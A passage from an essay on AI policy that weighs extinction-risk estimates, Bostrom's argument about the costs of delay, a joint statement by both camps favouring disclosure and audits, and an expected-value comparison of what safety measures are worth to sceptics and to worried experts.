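An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could believe that a year of safety research would reduce it by the required amount. That is impossible for an expert who puts the chance at 0.12%, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction. A decision rule that counts the victims of delay therefore still needs a probability of extinction.

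The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, but notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. Not everyone alive today welcomes the argument. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, calls acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent".

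The argument is strongest against a long or indefinite ban. It hardly applies to disclosure or whistleblower protection, which need not delay anything, and it applies to testing only to the extent that tests delay a useful release.

### Measures both camps would pay for

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and researchers from the AI Futures Project. They still disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within a decade, but they all wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire more technical experts. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether it would happen.

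This agreement is more informative than a unanimous vote for a disclosure law, because the signatories had thought hard about the risk and argued about it in public. It also shows that legislators removed something both sides wanted when they cut the audits from SB 53. However, a handful of writers can't speak for every expert, and they did not say in their statement how much a government should spend.

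Cost limits how far such agreement can go. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion accident. A sceptic puts the yearly chance of the accident at 0.12% and a worried expert puts it at 20%, which is as far apart as the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. Each year, the measure is worth:

- 0.12% × 10% × $1 trillion = $120 million to the sceptic
- 20% × 10% × $1 trillion = $20 billion to the worried expert

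Both should support the measure if it costs less than $120 million a year and oppose it if it costs more than $20 billion. Between those figures, the answer depends on whose probability the government believes. A disclosure law could easily cost less than $120 million, though it may also remove less than a tenth of the risk. Winter and Bullock think well-designed audits would burden companies only slightly more than disclosure would, so audits might also cost little enough for both to support.

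A cap that cost $1 trillion a year would not be worth it even by the worried expert's estimate in this example, because removing the whole risk would be worth only $200 billion. Supporters can reply that the cap is meant to prevent human extinction, a far greater loss, but they would still have to persuade people who put the probability close to zero.
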